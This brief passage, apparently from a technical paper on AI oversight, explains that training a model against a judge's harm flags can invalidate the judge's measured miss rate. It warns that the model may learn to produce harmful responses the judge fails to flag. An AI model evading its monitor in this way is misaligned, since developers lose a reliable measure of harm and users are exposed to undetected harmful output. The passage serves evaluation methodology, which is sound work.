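Training a model to avoid the judge's flags can also invalidate the miss rate $\mu$ measured before training. The model may learn to avoid harm, or it may learn to produce harmful responses that the judge doesn't recognize. Both changes reduce the number of flags, but the second raises $\mu$, so the developer needs new harmful examples from the trained model to measure it again.
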